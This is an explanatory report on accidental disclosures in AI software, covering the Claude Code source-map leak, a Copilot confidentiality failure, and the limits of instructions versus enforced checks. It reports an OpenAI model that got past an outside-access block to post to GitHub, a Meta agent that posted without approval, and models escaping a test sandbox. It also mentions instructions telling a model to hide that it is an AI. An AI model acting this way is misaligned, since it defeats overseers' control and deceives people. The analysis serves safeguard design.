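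Scanners may miss keys in agent "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions and code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing detectors do not cover keys that a skill contains within an ordinary sentence or prints where the model will read them.

A single leaked key can cause damage well beyond the assistant. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 credentials in public workspaces for OpenClaw, a popular personal AI assistant. One of them gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation.

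## How does a software release publish the source it was built from?

Many companies give customers a program but keep its source code private. Programmers write and edit the source, and a build tool turns it into a separate version meant only for computers to run. If a company accidentally includes one debugging file in the release, customers can get the source as well. Anthropic made this mistake with Claude Code in February 2025 and again in March 2026.

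### Bundles and source maps

Claude Code's programmers write in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with added notes on what type of data each variable holds. Suppose a TypeScript project contains a function called `memberDiscount`, which takes 10% off a `price`, with a comment above it about the sales team's wish to end the discount in June. Before release, a tool called a bundler removes the comment and the notes, which the computer doesn't need. It also shortens the names, perhaps changing `memberDiscount` to `a` and `price` to `b`, and joins the result to the code from every other file with almost no line breaks. The finished file is called a bundle, and its code is called minified.

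Because a bundle is not encrypted, a patient reader can work out that `a` takes a tenth off `b`, but can't recover the original names or learn about the sales team's plans.

Minified code is also hard for the company's own programmers to work with. An error report might show only that the program crashed at line 1, character 48,210. A source map solves this by recording the original file, line and name for each position in the bundle. *Inside Claude Code*, an account of the 2026 leak published by DeepLearning.AI, compares the map to a translation key.

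The map can also hold the full text of every original file, comments included, so that a debugging tool can display the right line on a computer that doesn't have the project. A short script can write that text back out as separate files.

### How npm decides which files to ship

Users could install Claude Code from npm, the package registry where other developers had accidentally published Claude Code settings files. To publish a package, a developer runs a command that gathers the project's files into an archive and uploads it. The archive includes everything the developer has not explicitly excluded, according to NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source*.

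InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* describes two ways to keep source maps out of an npm package. A developer can add `*.map` to the `.npmignore` exclusion list, or use the `files` field in `package.json` as an allowlist of files to publish.

If a changed build setting makes the bundler start producing a source map, an exclusion list without a pattern for source maps will let the file into the release, but an allowlist that names individual files will leave it out.

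But developers often put a whole output folder on the allowlist, and bundlers usually write the source map to that folder, next to the bundle. The release then includes the map, just as it would with an incomplete exclusion list.

InfoQ also recommends the command `npm pack --dry-run`, which shows what a package would contain without publishing it. NodeSource says inspecting a package takes about 10 seconds. The check works only if someone runs it for every release and notices the extra file.

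### Version 2.1.88

Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on 31 March 2026, though *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to late on 30 March. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the package included a 59.8-megabyte source map. At 4:23 a.m. US Eastern time on 31 March, Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain start-up Solayer Labs, announced the discovery on X and linked to an archive of the code. Within hours, other people had copied it to GitHub. InfoQ reported that the code contained about 1,900 files and over 512,000 lines.

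Reports differ on what the map contained. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) says it pointed to a zip archive of the source on Anthropic's own cloud storage. NodeSource says it also held the code. The map was easily large enough for that, since 512,000 lines at 40 characters a line come to about 20 megabytes. But a list of positions for a large program can also take up many megabytes, so the map's size doesn't show whether it held the code.

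Requiring a login for the archive could have prevented the leak if the map only pointed to the archive, but not if the map contained the code itself. Either way, Anthropic made a separate mistake by leaving the archive open, similar to the open storage containers at other companies.

Anthropic withdrew the version, and PiunikaWeb (2026) notes that the npm releases then went from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89. The company said the release had included "some internal source code" but no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan adds that the leak did not expose the Claude models' weights. The leaked code was only some of Anthropic's code, but Axios and InfoQ both describe it as the full source of Claude Code. The assurance about credentials is easier to believe than most such statements, because thousands of developers searched the code and would probably have publicised a working key.

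### What the readable source added

Some developers thought the press exaggerated the damage. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the minified code and the relevant prompts were already in the program every user had installed. InfoQ replied that publishing the original names, comments and structure was "a qualitatively different level of exposure".

The programmers' notes support InfoQ's view. VentureBeat reports that the source listed a false-claims rate of 29 to 30 per cent for the eighth version of a model codenamed Capybara, compared with 16.7 per cent for the fourth. If these figures were in comments, as VentureBeat implies, a bundler would normally have removed them.

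The source also showed features that Anthropic had built but not released, including Kairos, an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. Axios called this a detailed roadmap for competitors, but it may be a poor guide to Anthropic's plans. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the company drops most of its experiments and was "on the fence" about Kairos, according to Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, *Claude Code leak* (2026). Readers also found an instruction for the model to hide Anthropic's internal names when it contributes to public projects.

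Some of the code was valuable because outsiders didn't know how it worked. The Hacker News reports that Claude Code could add fake tool definitions to its requests to spoil the data of competitors who trained their own models on its outputs. A competitor who knows about the fakes can try to filter them out. The security company Straiker warned that attackers could now study how Claude Code shortens long conversations and write malicious text that survives the process, though Straiker had not seen such an attack.

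### The copies and the takedown

Anthropic tried to remove the copies under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that gives websites a strong incentive to take material down when a copyright owner sends a notice. GitHub links each repository to its forks, so disabling one can disable them all. To avoid this, GitHub announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) that owners would have to identify each fork they wanted removed, and that it would separate the others and leave them up.

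GitHub treated Anthropic's request differently, disabling the whole network of more than 8,100 repositories. PiunikaWeb explains that GitHub did so because the network exceeded 100 repositories and Anthropic had claimed that most of the forks infringed as much as the original.

Many of these had nothing to do with the leak. Anthropic also has a public Claude Code repository, which anyone may fork. The developer Daniel San received a notice about a fork of this repository that contained only skills, examples and documentation. The most likely explanation is that the leaked copy Anthropic named belonged to the same network of forks as its public repository. Cherny said the company had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it.

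Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, reports that Anthropic narrowed its takedown request within hours to one repository and 96 forks. That is about 1 per cent of what GitHub had disabled. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" removed, but the narrower request suggests that most of them were not copies or adaptations of the leaked code.

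Jenkins' title is also misleading, because 8,100 was the number of repositories, not notices. By her figures, GitHub handled only 2,661 DMCA notices in 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories. Anthropic's request temporarily disabled about a sixth as many repositories.

The takedown also left rewritten versions online. Overnight, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python, and published the result as Claw Code. No court has decided whether this infringes Anthropic's copyright. Jenkins also questions how much of the original code US copyright law protects, since the law requires a human author and Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of its own code.

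The number of people who copied the leaked source is hard to estimate. *Inside Claude Code* gives more than 40,000 forks, and The Hacker News gives 82,000 for a single repository. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* gives almost 100,000 for Claw Code. The two larger counts may refer to the same repository, because Claw Code's disclaimer suggests that it held the leaked TypeScript before Jin replaced it with Python. None of these figures includes people who downloaded the archive but never put it on GitHub.

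### Malware that used the leak as bait

Criminals used interest in the leaked code to spread malware. The Hacker News reports that the security company Zscaler found a GitHub repository where they pretended to offer the source and tricked visitors into running a malicious program. The program installed Vidar Stealer, which steals data from the victim's computer, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through that computer.

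Another apparent attack was probably a precaution by Anthropic. The leaked source referred to five helper packages that were not on npm, and someone soon published empty packages there under all five names. Clément Dumas, a security researcher, warned that this person could later add malware, which would reach anyone trying to build the leaked code. The Hacker News first reported this as an attack, but later wrote that Anthropic appeared to have reserved the names itself to keep attackers from taking them.

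An unrelated attack on the same day did put Claude Code users at risk. For about three hours, npm carried malicious versions of axios, a package Claude Code depends on, and anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during that time may have downloaded one. The attack began hours before Shou's post, and InfoQ treats it as separate from the leak.

### Three accounts of the cause

Most explanations from outside Anthropic cite a missing exclusion rule. InfoQ quotes the developer Gabriel Anhaia, who wrote that one misconfigured `.npmignore` or `files` field "can expose everything". A missing rule is a reasonable inference from the contents of the package, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

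Others blamed Bun, which Anthropic used to build Claude Code and whose developer it had bought. InfoQ says that Bun produces source maps unless programmers turn them off. NodeSource pointed to an open report of a bug that made Bun supply maps even when programmers had turned them off. But that bug report concerned the part of Bun that serves web pages, and Claude Code runs in a terminal. Cherny also said that Bun had not caused the leak. NodeSource itself blamed whoever ran Anthropic's release process, arguing that a company should check what its build tool produces.

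Cherny said that releasing Claude Code involved a few manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". He has not said which step. It may have been the one that removed the map or kept it out of the package, in which case his account and Anhaia's describe the same mistake. Anthropic has confirmed only that someone made an error in a manual step and that Bun was not at fault, which is less than many retellings suggest.

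Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards either did not check for source maps or depended on the step that went wrong. That would arguably be worse than a shortcut, because the same thing could have happened to an employee following the rules.

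Cherny said no one was fired, and that the team had improved its automation and was adding more checks. Futurism quotes him as saying the solution was to go faster, with "more automation" and Claude checking the results, instead of adding more process. Automating the step would remove the chance that someone forgets it. Having Claude check the results is less certain to help, since a model may miss a file on one release that it would catch on another. A fixed rule that rejects any package containing a map produces the same result every time.

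### The exposure of February 2025

Anthropic had made a similar mistake 13 months earlier. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025, including how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems, and that the company removed the software and took down the public code. Developers who examined that release found the source map inside the program file. One of them lost the map when an update replaced the file, then recovered it by pressing undo in his text editor.

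Copies of the code circulated this time too. Anthropic (2025) complained to GitHub about a project called OpenAGI in a takedown notice dated 10 March 2025. According to the project's description, its developer had extracted the TypeScript code from the official Claude Code package and removed the login requirement. Anthropic identified 11 forks, and GitHub disabled a network of 15 repositories.

Withdrawing a bad release does not stop the next one from containing the same sort of file, so Anthropic also needed a test that would examine every later package and block publication if it found source code. Anthropic has not said what it changed after the first exposure, so it may have had no such test, or one that missed the 2026 map. A test written for the 2025 mistake might have checked only for maps inside the program file, and the 2026 map was a separate file. Searching the finished package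 for a phrase that appears only in the programmers' comments would catch source text in either place. That search would miss a map that only pointed to an archive elsewhere, so the test should also reject every map.

InfoQ says the 2026 leak was "reportedly" the third of its kind, but gives no details of any other incident. Axios counts two such leaks.

### How small risks add up over many releases

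A team that rarely makes mistakes can still expect a leak eventually if it publishes often. Suppose each release has a chance *p* of including the source by accident. The chance that one release is safe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* releases in a row are all safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a thousand and the team makes 1,000 releases, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The chance passes 50 per cent at the 693rd release. A team that publishes every working day would reach 1,000 releases in about four years.

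These figures are illustrative, because no one has published an error rate for Claude Code or similar products. The formula also assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same for every release and that a mistake in one release does not change the chance of a mistake in the next. Real mistakes often persist. If someone deletes the line that excludes the map, every release will include the map until someone restores the line.

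Suppose instead that the 1,000 releases fall into 100 groups of ten, and that a wrong setting affects either a whole group or none of it. On average, one release in a thousand still leaks, but the chance of at least one leak falls to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 per cent. When a leak happens, it affects ten releases instead of one.

An automatic test that stops 99 out of 100 bad packages would reduce *p* to one in 100,000, and the chance of a leak over 1,000 independent releases from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. This holds only if the test's failures are independent too. A test that looks only for separate map files would miss a map inside the program file in every release.

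## What happens when a check is removed, skipped or replaced by an instruction?

An automatic test protects a company's releases only while it runs on every one of them. Suppose the script that scans each release for passwords blocks any release containing one. An engineer might delete the script, or move some files to a folder it doesn't search, and every later release would be at risk. Someone in a hurry might skip the script for a single release. Or the company might replace it with a line in its release guide asking staff, or an AI agent, to look for passwords. They may do so nearly every time, but nothing would block a release they didn't check.

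### Copilot and the confidential label

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The company can label an item "Confidential" and set a rule that keeps Copilot from using anything with that label. Microsoft says Copilot may still list such an item among its sources, but it does not open the item or use its content.

In early 2026 this rule was failing for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first raised the problem on 21 January and that Microsoft's advisory of 3 February blamed a "code issue". Microsoft was still rolling out a fix on 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February. Some customers therefore had the fault for at least 20 days, and possibly much longer, because Microsoft had not said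 whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change.

Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave no one access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The user had written the emails. If Microsoft is right, the fault was not strictly an accidental disclosure, because it didn't let any new person read anything.

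TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls Microsoft's reply true but irrelevant. Customers had correctly set rules for what Copilot could process, regardless of what the user was allowed to read. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with its own advisory. The rules still existed, but Copilot was not applying them in two folders.

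The fault could also have led to a real disclosure if a user had pasted Copilot's summary into a report for a wider audience without realising that part of it came from a confidential email. That email might have included other people's words, since TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably contain the incoming mail they reply to. None of these reports describes such a case.

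### Meta's two skipped checks

The Copilot rule failed for every labelled email in the two folders. A failure at Meta in March 2026 had a more serious result, although people and software skipped checks on only one piece of advice.

A Meta engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to the news site The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. Some of the answer was wrong, and another employee acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers could access large amounts of company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to Futurism.

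Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made data public. This is more reassuring than a similar statement about a store open to the whole internet, because only Meta's staff could have read the data, and only briefly. The reports do not specify which records Meta checked.

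Meta also disputed that the agent was to blame. A spokesperson said that it "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the employee knew from a disclaimer in the footer that the answer came from a bot. The spokesperson said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or done other checks.

This is a fair account of the last step, since a person made the change that exposed the data. But the engineer who used the agent might have corrected the answer if given the chance to review it before it appeared. Readers could see from the disclaimer where the advice came from, which is useful, but they still had to check for themselves whether it was correct.

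Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* says that Meta's internal report mentioned additional issues without specifying them. One may have been that Meta's systems let a single employee widen access to sensitive data without a second person's approval. It is also unclear whether Meta's software was supposed to block unapproved posts or someone had only told the agent to ask first. If the agent had only an instruction, the approval step was weak from the start.

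### An internal model posts to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a clearer case of a model acting against an instruction. In a test, an unreleased model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the small model.

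OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions tell entrants to submit them through a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and published its method on GitHub, getting past restrictions that should have blocked outside access.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude found the pull request, used the method and credited it. Owners of exposed data rarely learn whether anyone read it, but here the readers cited it. Unlike a leaked key, a training method can't be rotated, so anyone who had learned it could still use it after the pull request was closed.

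OpenAI's instruction to use Slack and its block on outside access both failed in the same test. Earlier models had given up on submitting to GitHub when they hit the block, so the block's weakness had not yet caused a leak.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and other incidents. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause it, then restored limited access. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to withdraw the model, but that the company apparently disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

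### Claude Code's "undercover" instructions

Anthropic has used instructions to prevent a similar kind of leak. When its employees use Claude Code to contribute to public software projects, a careless description of a change could reveal the name of an unreleased model. The source code that Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026 contained an "undercover" mode meant to prevent this.

Alex Kim, an independent developer who examined the code, found that the mode instructs the model never to mention internal codenames, Slack channels, internal repository names or the phrase "Claude Code". InfoQ reports that the model is also told not to mention unreleased version numbers or the fact that it is an AI. Anthropic leaves the working parts of the mode out of the public version.

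Ordinary code turns on Claude Code's undercover mode. The blogger finisky reports in *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* that it stays on unless the project is on a fixed allowlist of internal repositories, and that users can't force it off. The check therefore fails closed. Leaving the mode on by mistake gives Claude less credit for a contribution to an internal project, while leaving it off by mistake may put a codename into a public project's history, where Anthropic can't reliably erase it.

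Once the mode is on, however, it relies on the model to follow the instructions. The code can guarantee that the model receives an instruction to keep a name secret, but not that the name stays out of the finished text. No one has published figures on how often the model fails to comply, so the instructions may work very well. But they could not protect the names from a packaging error, and InfoQ notes the irony that such an error exposed the whole codebase, including the codenames.

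Some critics objected to the mode for a different reason. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports Kim's view that hiding codenames is reasonable, but that having the AI "actively pretend to be human" is different. The magazine asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply.

### Instructions and enforced blocks

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) explains to customers why an instruction gives weaker protection than a check. It calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for anything that absolutely must not happen. Claude will follow a written rule most of the time, but may fail to under pressure, in a long session or in an ambiguous situation. It may also fail because of prompt injection, where a file it reads contains text written to mislead it.

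Suppose a company wants to keep Claude Code from publishing anything in a folder of customer records. It could write "never publish files from this folder" in the project's instruction file. The software would give the model that sentence along with everything else it reads, and the model would consider it when deciding what to do. Anthropic describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration".

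The company could instead use a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs at a set moment, such as just before it executes a command. The hook would block any command that would publish something from the folder, regardless of the model's output. Administrators can also install organisation-wide settings that individual users can't override.

Anthropic also offers hooks that use a model to judge the command. These hooks always run, but the result still depends on the model's judgement.

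An instruction can also become less effective without anyone editing it. Anthropic says Claude follows instructions less strictly as more are added, particularly if some conflict, and warns that shared instruction files tend to grow because every team adds to them and no one deletes anything. Some instructions can be missing for part of a session. If a rule about customer records is in a subfolder's instruction file, Claude Code loads it only when the model reads something in that subfolder. When the conversation gets too long, the software shortens it and drops the rule until the model reads from the subfolder again.

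Even an agent that follows an instruction nearly every time may not be safe enough if it works all day, because small risks add up over many actions, as they do over many releases. The violations may also cluster, since a model that applies an ambiguous rule wrongly will probably make the same error whenever the situation recurs.

Enforced blocks also fail, as the Copilot rule and OpenAI's restriction on outside access both did, but engineers can test them more conclusively than instructions. A hook that blocks a command today will block it tomorrow unless someone changes the hook or something it depends on. When a model follows an instruction today, that is only some evidence of what it will do at the end of a much longer task.

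Instructions are still useful when no one can write an exact rule. A program can easily block the word "Capybara", one of Anthropic's codenames, but would probably miss "the big model we're launching in May". A model told to keep unreleased products secret might catch both. A company with such secrets could use an enforced block for the names and the instruction for paraphrases.

Neither people nor models always follow instructions. Anthropic released its source code because someone made an error in a manual step, and Meta's disclaimer depended on the reader acting on it.

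### Is it an accident if the model disobeys?

An accidental disclosure happens without an attack and without anyone intending it. The OpenAI case is hard to classify because the model acted against an explicit instruction.

The disclosure can be read as an accident. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the method on GitHub, and the model had two conflicting sets of instructions. A new employee who followed the contest's rules and forgot the manager's exception would have made an ordinary mistake. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long tasks, which is consistent with this reading. Transformer, writing about internal models in general, also considers misbehaviour more likely to come from a model's excessive efforts to follow orders than from an intent to do harm.

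Another view is that "accident" understates what the model did. Forgetting could explain why it chose GitHub over Slack, but not why it then got past a restriction on outside access. Most companies would treat the same act by an employee as a deliberate breach, even if the employee only wanted to finish the job. OpenAI also describes a different task in which the same model's output openly said it was working around a safeguard. That doesn't show what happened in the GitHub test, but it makes forgetting a less convincing explanation.

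The two answers mostly concern different parts of the definition. No human intended the disclosure, so it was accidental from OpenAI's point of view, and the company remains responsible for it as it would be for any other failure of its systems. But the data became public only after the model got past a barrier, which resembles an attack from inside. The second answer is more useful for choosing safeguards, because a check designed to catch mistakes may not stop a model that keeps trying to get past it.

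Meta's case is easier to classify. It was an accident on either view, because no one has reported that the agent overcame any barrier to post its answer, and its advice exposed the data only because a person followed it.

### Why people remove checks

People who remove a check usually have a reason that seems good at the time, and the most common is probably speed. A check takes time on every release, while the leak it guards against may never happen. TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails* reports that some experts responded to the Copilot fault by warning about how fast companies are adding AI features. This general warning does not establish that Microsoft hurried its tests, though Office 365 for IT Pros did find it odd that testing had missed the fault, since Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential email. The link with speed is more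 direct in other cases. One developer released a model before a required test, and Soviet cipher makers under wartime pressure duplicated pages meant to be used once.

False alarms also lead people to skip checks. Suppose a password scan wrongly stops one in 20 harmless releases, and one release in 1,000 contains a password. Over 1,000 releases, the team will see about 50 false alarms and one real one. A developer who overrides every alarm will be right about 98 per cent of the time, and will soon see no point in running the scan. People can also remove something important while trying to silence a warning, which is how a programmer weakened the encryption keys generated by Debian, a free operating system.

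OpenAI made the first version of its new monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt staff less often. It says it is doing this without weakening the safeguards. That is possible if the tuning makes the monitor better at telling harmless actions from harmful ones. But if OpenAI has only raised the threshold for an alarm, the monitor will also miss more real problems.

Developers sometimes remove checks on purpose for testing. To find out what a model can do, they need to see how it behaves when it doesn't refuse, so evaluations often use what Transformer calls "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's guardrails. Containing the model then depends on the other barriers around the test. The day after it disclosed the GitHub incident, OpenAI announced that models without guardrails had left the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broken into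 a database belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. This was an attack on another company, not an accidental disclosure, but it began with OpenAI removing a safeguard for a legitimate purpose.

### Why a missing check makes no noise

A check that stops working often goes unnoticed because most checks raise an alert only when they find a problem. If a password scan raises no alerts for a month, someone who sees only the alerts can't tell whether the releases were clean or the scan didn't run.

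The fault in Copilot may have looked like better service to users, because when the rule fails they get a complete answer instead of learning that Copilot has found something it can't disclose. Microsoft has told customers that Copilot will show a standard message whenever a company's policy keeps it from using some content. This will help people understand a block that works, but a user who sees no message still won't know whether there was nothing to block or the rule failed.

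Administrators initially had little more information. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) listed alerts and incident reports among the features missing from the rule when it was in preview in March 2025. But alerts would not necessarily have revealed the 2026 fault, since software that fails to recognise an email as protected would not normally raise an alert about it.

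The blogger works closely with these rules, and Microsoft's advisory listed his organisation as affected, but he did not notice the problem until a reader's comment alerted him to it. He then sent an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an email but could not disclose the contents, because the fix had reached his organisation by then. If he had asked a few weeks earlier, Copilot would probably have summarised the email, and he would have seen that the rule was not working.

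## Why do people and systems mistake which mode they are in?

When Copilot summarised a confidential email, nothing on the screen showed that the rule protecting it had failed, so the user carried on as if the rule were working. Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, studied such mistakes in the early 1980s, including those people made with text editors, and called them mode errors. A mode error occurs when the same action has different effects in different states of a system and whoever acts misjudges which state the system is in.

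Typing a password with Caps Lock on is a harmless example. The person presses the usual keys, but the letters come out as capitals and the computer rejects the password.

Norman wrote about people, but programs can fail in the same way, because a program acts on a record of what state something is in, and that record can be wrong. A mode-switching failure in an AI pipeline may come from a user or administrator who is mistaken about the mode, or from a faulty record.

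### Four combinations of belief and fact

Suppose an employee is storing customer transcripts in a folder that may be private or public. She may be right or wrong about which it is.

| She believes it is | It is actually | Result | How she finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Private | The transcripts stay private | She has no error to find |
| Public | Public | She keeps the transcripts elsewhere | She has no error to find |
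| Public | Private | Outsiders can't open the files she meant to share | Someone complains |
| Private | Public | Strangers can read the transcripts | Often she doesn't |

The transcripts leak only if she believes the folder is private when it is public. That belief also makes the leak worse, because she will store material there that she would keep out of a public folder. She could still publish something by mistake in a folder she knows is public, for instance by overlooking a name in a document, but that would be a mistake about what the document contains rather than about which mode she is in.

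Someone who thinks a public folder is private won't discover the mistake through her daily work, because everyone who already had access keeps it when the folder is made public. Similarly, a program runs normally with a debugging file left in the release, and a police radio still carries speech with its encryption off.

Complaints therefore prompt fixes to folders that are wrongly private but not to those that are wrongly public, just as they prompt fixes to omissions from an allowlist but not from an exclusion list. For example, someone extended Microsoft's signed link the day after it expired, but the link gave strangers access to private backups until an outside company noticed.

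### A control that users misread

ChatGPT lets users share a conversation by putting a copy on a web page and sending someone the link. In 2025, OpenAI added a tick box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text explaining that the chat could then appear in web searches. In July of that year, the magazine Fast Company reported that a Google search for shared chats returned nearly 4,500 of them, some about intensely personal matters.

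A ChatGPT conversation could be visible only to its owner, open to anyone with the link, or listed by search engines. Showing a chat to a friend required only the link, but a user could easily think the chat also had to be "discoverable" for the friend to see it. The link worked whether or not the user had ticked the "discoverable" box.

Whether these disclosures were accidental is debatable. Users had to choose to share the chat and then tick a box that came with an explanation, and some presumably wanted an audience. The number of search results doesn't show how many users misunderstood. But ticking a box is poor evidence of consent if the person misread what it did, and few people would knowingly publish an account of their own mental illness that a colleague could recognise. OpenAI removed the option within days. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the option had given people too many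 chances to share things by accident.

### A key whose powers changed

People can also be right about the mode at first and become wrong later, when someone else changes what an old object does.

A website that displays a Google map contains a Google API key. Google told developers for years that such keys were not secrets, and instructed those using Maps to paste the key into the page, where any visitor could read it. Google used the key mainly to identify which customer to bill. It then began using the same type of key to control access to Gemini, its family of AI models.

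Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes how this could harm a company. A developer puts a key on the company's website to display a map. Three years later, a colleague turns on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project to build a prototype. The key on the website now works for Gemini too, and Google warns neither of them. A stranger who copies the key can read files the company has uploaded to Gemini and run up charges on its account.

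The company could have prevented this by restricting the key to Maps. But Google left new keys unrestricted by default. Although it displayed a warning about unauthorised use, a developer who had read that the keys weren't secret had little reason to worry.

Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 keys that Gemini accepted. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini interface existed.

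This is a count of usable keys, not of companies that lost data. Truffle Security tested Google's key by requesting a list of available models, which showed that Gemini accepted the key but not that the key gave access to any private files. But there were probably more such keys, because Common Crawl covers only part of the web.

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun blocking them from Gemini. It was still working on the underlying cause on 2 February 2026, and Leon had seen no concrete result when he published his findings later that month. Google also said new keys from AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, would work only with Gemini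 by default. It said it would block leaked keys and planned to notify their owners.

Google's first reply has some logic, since an unrestricted key is supposed to work with every service the project has enabled. Leon objects that the key was harmless when the developer published it and became dangerous only afterwards. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the mistake was easy to make and pointed out that Maps keys are public by design, while Gemini keys "absolutely should not be shared".

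Norman advised designers to give different modes different commands, so that a command meant for one would do no harm in another. Leon similarly proposes one type of key that can be published and another that must be kept secret, which would let developers tell from the key itself whether it belongs on a web page.

### A connection that was not empty

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history because of a fault in how OpenAI's software tracked its connections.

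OpenAI kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, so that its servers didn't have to check the main database for every request. The servers shared a pool of connections to Redis and reused each one when it became free. The explanation in OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* is easier to follow with two invented users, Ana and Ben:

1. Ana opens ChatGPT. The server takes a free connection and asks Redis for her chat titles.
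2. Something cancels the request after the server has sent it but before the server has read the answer.
3. The server puts the connection back in the pool as if it were empty, although Ana's titles are still due to arrive on it.
4. Ben opens ChatGPT, and the server uses the same connection to ask for his titles.
5. The server reads the first answer on the connection, which is Ana's, and displays her titles to Ben.

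The server matched answers to requests by their order alone, so a single unread answer was enough to put them out of step.

In most cases Ben would have got an error message instead. If Ana's leftover answer was a list of titles and Ben's request was for payment details, the software couldn't use the answer and the request failed. When both requests were for the same type of data, the answer looked valid because the software couldn't distinguish Ana's data from Ben's.

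The bug was in redis-py, a free library that OpenAI used to communicate with Redis. It became a serious problem at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI changed its server and unintentionally caused a surge in cancelled requests. The surge left more connections with an unread answer.

The fault may also have exposed the payment information of 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. This information included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards. Some subscription emails went to the wrong people.

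OpenAI believed that very few subscribers' details were revealed to someone else, but gave no number. The claim is plausible, because another subscriber would have had to open a misdirected email or visit the subscription page during those hours. The company could not rule out a few earlier cases.

OpenAI praised the library's maintainers for acting swiftly, though selfboot.cn (2023), a programming blog, describes several attempts at a fix. OpenAI also added its own check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. This check protects more broadly than the fix because it should catch a mismatch even if a different bug causes it.

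### A privacy mode that fails further along the route

Some customers choose the right privacy mode but depend on companies they have never heard of to apply it. A developer might send requests to OpenRouter, a service that offers many models through one interface. OpenRouter passes each request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own or rented computers, and the provider may pass it on.

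Customers can often ask for "zero data retention", which *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes as a promise that companies will not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. The promise holds only if every company that handles the text keeps it. If a request passes through four companies and each independently honours the setting 95 per cent of the time, all four will honour it about 81 per cent of the time.

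HD Moore, chief research officer at the cybersecurity company Dragos, tested what happened to prompts along these routes. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (19 November 2026), he reported three breaches of providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero-retention settings.

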